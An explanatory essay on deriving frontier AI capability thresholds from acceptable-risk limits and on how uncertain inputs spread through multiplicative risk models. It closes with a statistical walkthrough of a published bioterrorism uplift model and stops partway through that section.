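# How uncertain inputs move AI capability thresholds derived from acceptable risk

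## How a limit on risk becomes a limit on AI capability

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. Frontier AI companies began to publish such thresholds in 2023, and the largest now track three areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. A capability threshold describes what a system can do, not how much harm would follow from giving people access to it or how much harm anyone should accept.

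Regulators in older industries use risk thresholds, which are limits on the risk society will accept, stated either as a probability and size of harm or as an amount of expected harm per year. In principle, an analyst can calculate a capability threshold from a risk threshold by modeling how AI capability leads to harm and solving for the capability at which the risk reaches the limit. This derived threshold can be no more accurate than the numbers in the model, and several of those are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

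### Two kinds of limit

British nuclear regulation uses risk thresholds. The regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant running for one year) and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The operator must keep the estimated risk low enough, whatever reactor design it uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this rule with frontier AI, where developers mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds.

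One example of a capability threshold is the "High" level for biology in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to the wording quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021. An evaluator can test for that, but the definition gives no figures for how many novices would try, how many would succeed or how many people would die.

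The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, compares four types of threshold. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. They are easy to check but a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms may let someone build a high-risk system with less computation. Risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm but are the hardest to apply. Capability thresholds fall in between, and the brief calls them an effective compromise. Outcome thresholds start from a list of intolerable outcomes, and the tester checks whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one.

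### Three steps from risk to capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest account of how to connect the two limits. Its procedure has three steps.

The first step is to define the risk threshold, including what it covers and how strict it is. American aerospace regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk hardly changed, rising from 90 to 100 in a million. Similarly, an AI limit for biological attacks alone has to be lower than a limit for all misuse. Regulators also differ enormously in how strict they are. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found acceptable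 likelihoods from one in a million per year down to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. This spread reflects choices about safety more than ignorance of the facts, and anyone who copies a limit from another industry also adopts that industry's choice about safety. AI has no settled limit of its own, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the lack of widely agreed criteria as a persistent challenge.

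The next step is to build the risk model, a chain of quantities leading from an AI capability to an amount of harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide the work into laying out the causal steps from hazard to harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. A model's score on a capability test is an input to this chain, and the output is measured in deaths or dollars. Ideally the chain would cover every path to harm, but Koessler and colleagues think this is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology and suggest starting with a few key scenarios. Any omitted path then counts as zero risk, which makes the derived threshold more lax.

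In the third step, the analyst looks for the capability at which risk would exceed the limit, mainly using the risk model. Near misses, small-scale harms, trend extrapolation and sensitivity analysis (testing how a model's result changes with its inputs or assumptions) can also help. This capability becomes the trigger, and the analyst should be able to use the same model to identify which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit.

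Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

### Why the risk threshold should inform and not decide

If society cares about risk itself, a developer could skip the capability threshold and compare each new model's estimated risk with the limit. Most other industries work this way. American aviation rules, for instance, require failures that prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight-hours.

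Koessler and colleagues advise against relying on this for AI, mainly because the risk estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points. Results from capability tests are much less uncertain. A company whose launch depends on a risk estimate also has an incentive to produce a low one, and the process is subjective enough to let it.

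They still want developers to set risk thresholds. A risk threshold lets a developer apply the same strictness to cyberattacks and to biological weapons, since it measures both in the same unit of harm. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions primarily on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates may also inform a release decision directly, but they should not determine either the capability thresholds or the release decision alone. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows more risk than its risk threshold permits and keep it anyway, because the capability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate.

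This advice is sensible, but it mostly moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. Analysts face less commercial pressure months before a launch than the week before, but they have the same thin data. If they get the number of attackers wrong by a factor of ten, the error carries into the capability threshold, where readers can't see it because the threshold states only what a model must not be able to do. When inputs are that uncertain, a company will nearly always have good reason to distrust the estimate. How much weight the risk threshold deserves depends on how far such errors move the capability threshold, which has to be calculated.

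### The basic product

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm that results. With the effect of AI as a factor of its own, the product is:

**expected harm per year = attempt rate × baseline success probability × uplift × damage per success**

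The attempt rate is how many attacks of a given kind people try per year. Murray and colleagues split it into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI could draw in new attackers and speed up existing ones. The baseline success probability is the chance that an attempt succeeds without help from the AI system in question. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the harm, so an uplift of 1 means no effect. Damage per success is the average harm from a successful attack, measured in deaths or money.

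Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people has the same expected harm as a certain 1,000 deaths a year. Many people would not find the two equally acceptable, which is one reason regulators often set separate limits for events that kill many people at once.

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 200 attempts a year, 5% succeed without AI, and each success costs $10 million. The ten successful attacks cause a baseline harm of $100 million a year. An AI system with an uplift of 2 raises the total risk to $200 million a year, so the risk added by AI is $100 million. Replacing the uplift in the formula with the uplift minus one gives the added risk directly.

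Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Choosing the baseline is difficult. It could be a world without AI, or the present world with its existing AI systems, including competitors'. If a developer may also count the systems it expects competitors to release, each company can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. The no-AI baseline is becoming harder to observe. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect data on attacks carried out without frontier AI to grow scarce as attackers start using AI in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

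A single uplift factor also doesn't show where the increase comes from. An uplift of 3 could mean that AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate by half. Anterola and colleagues use separate values for attempts, success and damage, with and without AI, and add up the differences across types of attack. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, a 5% success rate can rise at most twentyfold. An uplift in percentage points is also not interchangeable with a multiple, since five extra points double a success rate of 5% but multiply a success rate of 0.1% by 51.

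### Putting a range on a number

Analysts usually report an uncertain input as a 90% interval, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of an estimate. If an analyst is well calibrated, the true value should fall outside the interval about one time in ten.

Cybercrime happens every day, yet the range of estimates for its damage is still wide. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in global damage per year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on a survey of 27 earlier figures, two large surveys of victims and data on security spending. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate, as a lower bound.

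Analysts have far less data on rare attacks, so they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates, with ranges, from experts. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range.

They combine the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input, with more plausible values drawn more often, then multiplies the values together and records the product. It repeats this many times. The products form a distribution for the harm, which gives a middle value and a 90% interval.

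### How developers set thresholds now

Little of this appears in the thresholds that developers use. Most are if-then rules: if evaluations show that a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place before work or release goes ahead. Anterola and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published safety policies. They conclude that companies set the thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

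OpenAI applied such a rule on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new security holes in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to use them without a human directing each step. The finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. The rule served its purpose, although it contains no estimate of how many attacks would follow or what they would cost. Its wording may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. A later OpenAI proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, would base shared industry thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside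 other evaluations. Perplexity is less directly related to harm than a test of hacking skill is, and the proposal includes no risk calculation.

Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold. Its cyber threshold applies when a model gives enough uplift "for additional expected harm at severe scale", but it doesn't quantify "severe". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers, because the framework refers only to "severe public safety risks". California's frontier AI law, SB 53, quantifies catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but sets no numerical limit on its probability.

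Developers have reasons to describe risk in words instead of numbers. The Frontier Model Forum points to the lack of historical data and the chance of unprecedented failures, and a precise-looking number that nobody can support may be worse than an openly imprecise description. Murray and colleagues answer that a number can at least be publicly shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and yearly damage does not rise, someone can find the mistake, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to refute.

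Anterola and colleagues estimate that a publicly accessible model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. They compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from the California law as a rough yardstick. Moving the $500 billion baseline to the bottom of its interval cuts the estimate to about $14 billion, still well above the reference level. But this varies only one input, and most of the others are the researchers' own priors, meaning what they believed about each quantity before seeing the evidence. They did not run a Monte Carlo simulation. The basic product has four factors, and for rare attacks each may be as uncertain as the baseline. If each could be off by a factor of ten, it is unclear how useful the derived threshold would be.

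## Why a product of uncertain numbers is more uncertain than its factors

If four numbers could each be wrong by a factor of ten, their product could be wrong by as much as a factor of 10,000. That happens only if all four errors are in the same direction, and independent errors usually aren't. An analyst who overestimates the number of attackers may underestimate the damage each one does, and the two errors partly cancel. The product is still more uncertain than any of its factors, and we can use logarithms to calculate by how much.

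### Adding on a logarithmic scale

Without uplift, the basic product is H = A × S × D, or attempt rate times success probability times damage per success. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

**log H = log A + log S + log D**

With base-10 logarithms, one unit is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten.

Analysts often give inputs like these a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows the bell curve. This suits a positive quantity that is as likely to be ten times above the best guess as ten times below it. The best guess here is the median, the value with half the probability on each side. The standard deviation measures the width of a bell curve, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Variances add up when the inputs are independent,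 meaning that learning the value of one would not change an analyst's estimate of the others:

**variance of log H = variance of log A + variance of log S + variance of log D**

A sum of independent bell curves is also a bell curve, so H is lognormal too.

The earlier hypothetical attackers made 200 attempts a year, succeeded 5% of the time and did $10 million of damage per success. Treat these figures as medians and give each a 90% interval of ten times either way: 20 to 2,000 attempts, 0.5% to 50%, and $1 million to $100 million. (These intervals are wider than the one Anterola and colleagues give for the damage from all cybercrime.) The calculation then goes as follows:

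1. Each interval extends one order of magnitude either side of its median, so the standard deviation of each logarithm is 1 ÷ 1.645 = 0.608.
2. The variance of each logarithm is 0.608², or about 0.37.
3. The three variances add up to about 1.11.
4. The standard deviation of log H is √1.11, or about 1.053.
5. The 90% interval for log H extends 1.645 × 1.053 = 1.73 either way, and 10^1.73 is about 54.

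Yearly harm therefore has a median of $100 million and a 90% interval from about $1.9 million to $5.4 billion, which spans 3.5 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the three low ends and the three high ends separately gives a range of $100,000 to $100 billion, which spans six. The forum post *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations* works through the same case using the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th. Multiplying the extremes gives a ratio of a million, but the correct ratio is about 2,900.

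The 1.73 in the last step is the square root of three. If each of n independent inputs has a 90% interval that spans a factor of k either way, the product's interval spans a factor of k^√n either way. Four inputs with tenfold intervals therefore make the product uncertain by a factor of 100 either way, far less than the 10,000 that comes from multiplying the four factors together. When the widths differ, the analyst squares each one (in orders of magnitude), adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum, so the widest input has the most effect. For example, one input uncertain by a factor of 100 and two uncertain by a factor of 3 give a product uncertain by a factor of about 130.

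These calculations don't need a Monte Carlo simulation. *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (Slob, 1994) gives the formulas for lognormal inputs, which Slob notes can be worked out on a desk calculator. Even when the inputs are not lognormal, a product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, because its logarithm is a sum of many terms and such sums tend towards a normal distribution.

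### The mean is not the best guess

The distribution of harm is symmetrical in orders of magnitude but very lopsided in dollars. Starting from the median of $100 million, harm can fall by at most $100 million, but it can rise by many billions. The high values pull the mean above the median. For a lognormal,

**mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2)**

where σ² is the variance of the natural logarithm. A natural logarithm is 2.303 times the base-10 logarithm, so σ² is 1.11 × 2.303², or about 5.88. Half of that is 2.94, and exp(2.94) is about 19. Expected harm is therefore about $1.9 billion a year, 19 times the best guess.

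Suppose a regulator sets a risk threshold of $1 billion a year for this kind of attack. The best guess of $100 million is a tenth of that limit, but the expected harm is almost twice the limit. A limit on expected harm should be compared with the mean rather than the best guess, even if the guess is a fair one. The regulator might instead limit the probability that harm exceeds $1 billion, which is 17% here.

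If the inputs are independent, the expected harm is the product of their means. Each of the three inputs in the example has a mean 2.66 times its median, so the expected harm is 2.66³, or about 19, times the product of the medians.

This makes expected harm easy to calculate, but it doesn't make the result more reliable. More than half of the $1.9 billion comes from the top 1% of the distribution, and an expert who gives a 5th and a 95th percentile has given no opinion about that region. Most of the mean therefore depends on the assumption that the bell curve still holds there.

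The formula also means that greater uncertainty raises expected harm. If an analyst keeps every median fixed and widens every interval, the mean rises and may exceed a limit that it previously met. This increase is reasonable even if attacks have not become more dangerous, because someone who knows less about a danger should give more weight to the possibility that it is very large. But it also gives a developer who wants a low figure a reason to claim narrow intervals.

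### What multiplying best guesses conceals

The standard published demonstration concerns the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy has so many stars and yet nobody has seen any sign of another civilisation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that much of the puzzle comes from multiplying single estimates.

Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy model in which nine factors multiply together to give the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint, 0.1, gives a probability of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10^44. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21%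 of the draws.

Both calculations give an average of 100 civilisations, so the midpoints gave the right mean. The mistake is to treat 100 as a known number. It is an average over some galaxies with thousands of civilisations and many with hardly any, and the median is about 9.

For their main result, Sandberg and colleagues used the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. Published estimates of that number run from 0.0003 to 100 million. When they gave each factor a distribution, they found a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32, with a 52% probability that the number is below one. The mean alone suggests a crowded galaxy, even though the same model makes it slightly more likely than not that we are alone.

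Most of that gap comes from one factor, the rate at which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, based largely on their own judgement. They also tried picking each factor at random from the values in the literature, which relies less on their judgement, and still found a 30% probability of fewer than one civilisation. Seven factors are too few to smooth out the effect of such a wide one, so the distribution of the product has two humps instead of the single hump of a lognormal.

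No input to an AI risk model is uncertain by close to 50 orders of magnitude, so the gap between mean and median will be far smaller. But the toy model's factors ranged only from 0 to 0.2, and using their midpoints still badly misstated the chance of an empty galaxy. For attacks, the outcome that best guesses leave out is usually very large harm. Someone who saw only the $100 million figure in the example above would have no reason to suspect a 17% chance of harm above $1 billion.

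### Multiplying upper bounds

A cautious analyst might instead use the 95th percentile of every input. The example then becomes 2,000 attempts × 50% × $100 million, or $100 billion a year, which is 1,000 times the median. That is three orders of magnitude above the median. With a standard deviation of 1.053 orders of magnitude, it is 2.85 standard deviations above, at about the 99.8th percentile of the product. The analyst may have wanted a 1-in-20 chance of underestimating the harm but has ended up with about 1 in 460.

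Risk analysts argued about this effect in the early 1990s, mainly over pollution rules. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* criticised the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) programme for cleaning up contaminated land. The agency's goal was that no more than 5–10% of the exposed population should face a risk above its target, but in its guidance it told analysts to combine several cautious assumptions. The resulting clean-ups gave far more protection than the goal required.

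*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) gives the general rule that multiplying several independent inputs, each set at the same upper percentile, produces a result at a higher percentile of the product. How much higher depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two ways to measure the excess. One is the percentile actually reached, which is the 99.8th in the example. The other is the analyst's figure divided by the product's value at the intended percentile, here $100 billion ÷ $5.4 billion, or about 19. Cullen also examined five published simulations and found that conservatism sometimes compounded dramatically and sometimes much less.

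The number of factors in the model therefore changes the safety margin, although nobody chose it for that purpose. With four tenfold inputs instead of three, the same procedure reaches the 99.95th percentile. Splitting one factor into two can make an estimate more cautious without any new information about the danger. *The Perils of Prudence* similarly criticized uneven caution for leading regulators to control some small risks too tightly while tolerating more severe ones. A company that multiplied upper bounds together in both its biological and its cyber models could end up stricter about one than the other, which would defeat one of the main purposes of a risk threshold.

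The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, which presents the view of some members of a committee that reviewed the EPA's methods, defends caution. It points out that a very uncertain quantity can have a mean close to its upper percentiles. If the standard error is a factor of ten either way (much wider than a 90% interval of a factor of ten either way), the mean is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median. For still wider distributions, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile. An analyst who multiplies the 95th percentiles of such quantities underestimates expected harm, and each further factor makes the underestimate worse.

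This argument is correct, but it applies only when uncertainty is extreme. The mean of a lognormal exceeds its 95th percentile only when the 90% interval extends more than a factor of about 220 either side of the median. When each input's interval extends a factor of ten either way, multiplying the 95th percentiles gives about 53 times the expected harm, so Bogen's warning applies even to someone who cares only about the mean.

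Simulation avoids the problem because the analyst can enter the full distribution of each input and choose the level of caution once, at the end. In May 1997, the EPA adopted a policy accepting Monte Carlo analysis as a viable tool, given adequate data and credible assumptions (*Report of the Workshop on Selecting Input Distributions for Probabilistic Assessments*).

### When inputs move together

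So far we have assumed that the inputs are independent. But weak defences might raise both the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does, and an expert with a gloomy view of security may give figures that are too high for every input. Either would make the inputs positively correlated, meaning that high values tend to occur together, so their errors would reinforce each other instead of cancelling.

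Data can make two factors negatively correlated. Suppose incident records show about ten successful attacks a year, but nobody knows how many attempts failed. The more attempts there were, the lower the success rate must be. An analyst who samples the number of attempts and the success rate independently will generate simulated years with 1,000 successes, which the records rule out.

To include correlation, the analyst adds twice the covariance of each pair of logarithms to the sum of the variances. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. For three equally uncertain inputs in which every pair of logarithms has the correlation r, this multiplies the variance of log H by 1 + 2r. In the example the results are:

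| Correlation of each pair | 90% interval of the product, either way | Mean as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 17 times | 4.3 |
| 0 | 54 times | 19 |
| 0.2 | 112 times | 61 |
| 0.5 | 280 times | 360 |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 6,800 |

The median is $100 million in every row. Multiplying the inputs' extremes gives the right interval only in the bottom row, where the inputs are perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.5 raises expected harm from $1.9 billion to about $36 billion, even though the range of each input is unchanged.

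These effects are larger than some of the older literature might suggest. *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment* (Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg, 1995) studied pairs of inputs and found that correlation had relatively small effects overall. It also noted that earlier work had found small effects in the main part of the distribution "unless the correlation and variances are large". Tenfold intervals mean large variances, so the finding of small effects doesn't carry over to this case.

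Analysts also rarely know the correlation. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, shows how much this can matter even for inputs known quite precisely. He multiplies two lognormal quantities with medians of 2 and 5, which vary by only about 10% and 20%, and calculates how often the product exceeds 14. If the quantities are independent, it does so 6.5% of the time. If nothing is known about how they depend on each other, the figure could be anything from 0 to 25%. Trying every possible correlation does not cover this range, because correlation measures only one simple kind of dependence. For example, two inputs might be unrelated in ordinary years but both rise sharply in a crisis.

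### Caps and the choice of distribution

A probability cannot exceed 1, but a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. In the example, where the success rate has a median of 5%, about 1.6% of draws exceed 100%. Setting those draws to 100% lowers the expected harm by about 11%. The cap matters much more for attacks that often succeed. A success rate with a median of 30% can be ten times lower than that, but only 3.3 times higher. With the same tenfold interval, about a fifth of the draws would exceed 100%, and capping them cuts the mean success rate from 80% to 43%.

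The cap also means that uplift must be low when the baseline success probability is high. A simulation that draws the two independently and ignores the cap will include success probabilities above 100%. These values fall at the top of the distribution, where they inflate the mean most.

An analyst has to choose the shape of each distribution, because the stated range does not determine it. Suppose three analysts use the medians and intervals from the example. One uses lognormals and finds an expected harm of $1.9 billion. Another uses triangular distributions, which peak at the stated median and fall in a straight line to zero at each end of the interval, and finds $5.1 billion. The third treats every value in the interval as equally likely and finds $12.9 billion. The choice of shape alone changes the answer by a factor of almost seven. Bukowski and colleagues likewise concluded that the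 choice of distribution probably matters more than whether the analyst includes correlations.

Ferson argues that treating every value as equally likely adds information nobody has. He asked a mailing list for risk analysts for the product of two numbers, given only that one lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied said only that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third proposed a probabilistic approach, mostly drawing both numbers from uniform distributions. That method makes products in the middle of the range much more likely than products near the ends, which nothing in the problem justifies.

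Ferson's objection is strongest for quantities that vary from case to case, where a probability should match a real frequency. He allows that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number, and many inputs to AI risk models are closer to that. Still, he prefers to multiply the extremes, which gives the full six orders of magnitude in the worked example. An analyst can narrow that range to 3.5 orders only by assuming that the inputs are independent and lognormal, and experts who give only ranges have endorsed neither assumption.

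## A bioterrorism model with stated ranges

The three-factor example used invented inputs. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates the inputs for a real danger and gives each one a 90% interval. Righetti wanted to know how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI taught more people to make a dangerous virus.

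His model covers only attacks in which one person, or a group of up to five acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, releases an engineered virus. He counts the result as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He leaves out states, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, and suggests reading his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

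Righetti chose a capability threshold (a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates who can complete a laboratory task) and estimated the risk that would follow, rather than starting from a risk threshold and deriving the capability threshold from it.

### Six factors and three groups

The model is a longer version of the basic product:

**deaths per year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalization × escalation × deaths per epidemic**

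- Actors are people with a given level of education and enough money to equip themselves.
- Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a known virus about as complex as influenza under ideal conditions.
- Operational success is the share of those people who could also manage everything outside the laboratory, including not getting caught.
- Radicalization is the share who would spend at least a month of a given year trying to cause an epidemic.
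- Escalation is the chance that a released virus kills more than 10,000 people.
- Deaths per epidemic is the toll if it does.

The first three factors give the number of people who could carry out an attack, and the radicalization factor converts that into a yearly number of attacks. Righetti represents AI by changing the model's inputs instead of adding a separate factor for it.

He estimates the first four factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The baseline inputs for the STEM graduates are:

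| Factor | Estimate | 90% interval | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 million | 10–40 million | High |
| Laboratory success | 1% | 0.1–4% | Low |
| Operational success | 26% | 10–70% | Medium |
| Radicalization, per million people per year | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 | Low |
| Escalation | 20% | 10–40% | Low |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 0.1–10 million | High |

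The ratings describe how much evidence exists, not how precisely it determines the value. Deaths per epidemic is rated "high" even though its interval spans a factor of 100, while escalation is rated "low" with an interval that spans only a factor of four.

### Where the inputs come from

Righetti bases most of his count of actors on official statistics. American universities award about 435,000 STEM bachelor's degrees a year. He multiplies this by 25 year-groups of graduates, rather than the 45 of working age, because fewer people took such degrees in the past and skills fade. He then multiplies by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment and by 3.5 to scale from the United States to the world. The result is about 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million. The same method, adjusted after a comparison with private sources, gives about 150,000 biology PhDs and 200 million other people.

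Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Righetti found no public test of how well novices manage this kind of work, and the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. One earlier report gave novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled individuals 55–75%. Righetti also drew on *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose median expert answers imply about 1% for graduates and 11% for PhDs. As a rough check, he borrowed error rates from other technical work, which pointed to about 0.02% for graduates and 13% for PhDs. He settled on 1% for graduates, fifty times the check's figure, and 20% for PhDs.

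These percentages also depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of those who put in one month, 32% go on to three months, 16% to six and 8% to a year. The median survey respondent gave a graduate a 0.8% chance of success at three months and 7% after a year. These figures imply that people who last at least six months account for 85% of the graduates' successes, although most would-be attackers give up long before that. To raise the overall success rate much, an AI system would therefore have to speed up the work so much that it helped people who would otherwise quit.

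To estimate the chance of operational success, Righetti collected comparisons from other fields. Two of 32 recorded post-war plots to assassinate an American president at least injured the target, which he treats as a lower bound of 6%. In a set of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 78%. In a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 cases. From these and other comparisons, he puts the rate for novices in general at about 20%. He then raises this estimate because anyone who has passed the laboratory stage is probably unusually capable or determined. Laboratory success and operational success are therefore positively correlated in his model, but he accounts for this by adjusting the operational estimate instead of adding a correlation to the simulation.

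Radicalization is the least certain input relative to its size. Righetti's comparisons with past attempts to use weapons of this kind suggest a rate of about 0.01 people per million per year, and the assassination plots suggest about 0.1. His figure for STEM graduates, 0.03, is almost exactly midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Survey answers were far higher, but he gave them little weight because some seemed absurd. Public records may also miss most attempts. American records show about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year have such intentions. He gives PhDs ten times the rate of STEM graduates, partly because people who expect to succeed are more likely to try.

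Righetti multiplies three judgements to estimate the probability of escalation: a 40% chance that some known viral design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that could, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He relies heavily on private conversations and withholds details that might help an attacker, so readers cannot check this input as they can the others. Survey respondents split into two camps over whether a suitable design exists. The interval of 10–40% looks narrow given how sharply experts disagree.

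Estimates of an epidemic's death toll come from records of natural pandemics, since nobody has caused one deliberately. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out events that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so a few very large, very unlikely pandemics account for much of the average.

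### The baseline result

Righetti ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations. The baseline estimates are 89,000 people [23,000–405,000] able to carry out an attack, a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year [0.02–1.4%], and 2,000 deaths a year [146–35,000].

The square-root rule for combining intervals reproduces part of this. For biology PhDs, the intervals extend 0.5 orders of magnitude either way for the number of actors, 0.5 for laboratory success, 0.2 for operational success and 1 for radicalization. The rule combines these into 1.24 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 17, either way. Righetti's simulated attack rate for this group runs from 0.02% to 6% a year, also a factor of 17 either way.

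The interval for the three groups together is narrower, at 0.1–8%. Adding the groups narrows the range only if their errors are largely independent, but Righetti used much the same evidence about motives for all three. If he misjudged how rare such motives are, he probably erred in the same direction each time, and the interval should be wider than the one he reports.

He also describes the 2,000 deaths as "expected", although this is the median of the simulations. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750. A lognormal distribution with his interval has a mean about four times its median, so expected deaths would be closer to 8,000 a year. Righetti told his reviewers to choose the tails of their distributions carefully. For example, a lognormal with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million deaths averages 2.7 million, and cutting it off at 10 million lowers the average to 1.7 million.

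### Crossing two capability thresholds

In the main AI scenario, a system passes two tests. The first is a randomised trial in which 100 STEM graduates have three months and $100,000 to complete a laboratory task about as difficult as making influenza virus. Some use the best available AI without its usual refusals, while the others have the internet and AI from 2023. The system passes if it raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. In the second test, graduates use AI to write attack plans, and the system passes if judges chosen by the American national security community give the plans an average score of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

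Righetti applies the trial result directly in the model, raising the graduates' chance of laboratory success from 1% to 11%. This increase may be too large, since the trial's participants have a working laboratory and a cash incentive to finish, whereas he estimates that only a third of would-be attackers last three months. But attackers who continue beyond three months would succeed more often than the trial suggests. He also doubles the PhDs' chance of laboratory success and raises other people's tenfold. He doubles the radicalization rate of everyone except the PhDs, reasoning that more people will try something that has become easier.

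The scenario's name mentions two capabilities, but only the laboratory one changes the numbers. Passing the planning test has no net effect because Righetti assumes that AI makes operational success more likely, but that the larger group of people who now pass the laboratory stage is less exceptional, and that these two effects roughly cancel.

With these changes, the number of capable people rises elevenfold to 981,000 [206,000–4.87 million]. The chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold to about 1.05% a year [0.15–12.75%], and median deaths rise to 14,000 a year [about 1,200–305,000]. Risk grows less than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable belong to groups that are less willing to attack. The intervals for the chance of an epidemic before and after the changes overlap from 0.15% to 1.4%, although their shared inputs would tend to move both results up or down together.

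The table shows which groups the risk comes from, with arrows for the inputs that AI changes. The bottom row is the product of the four rows above it.

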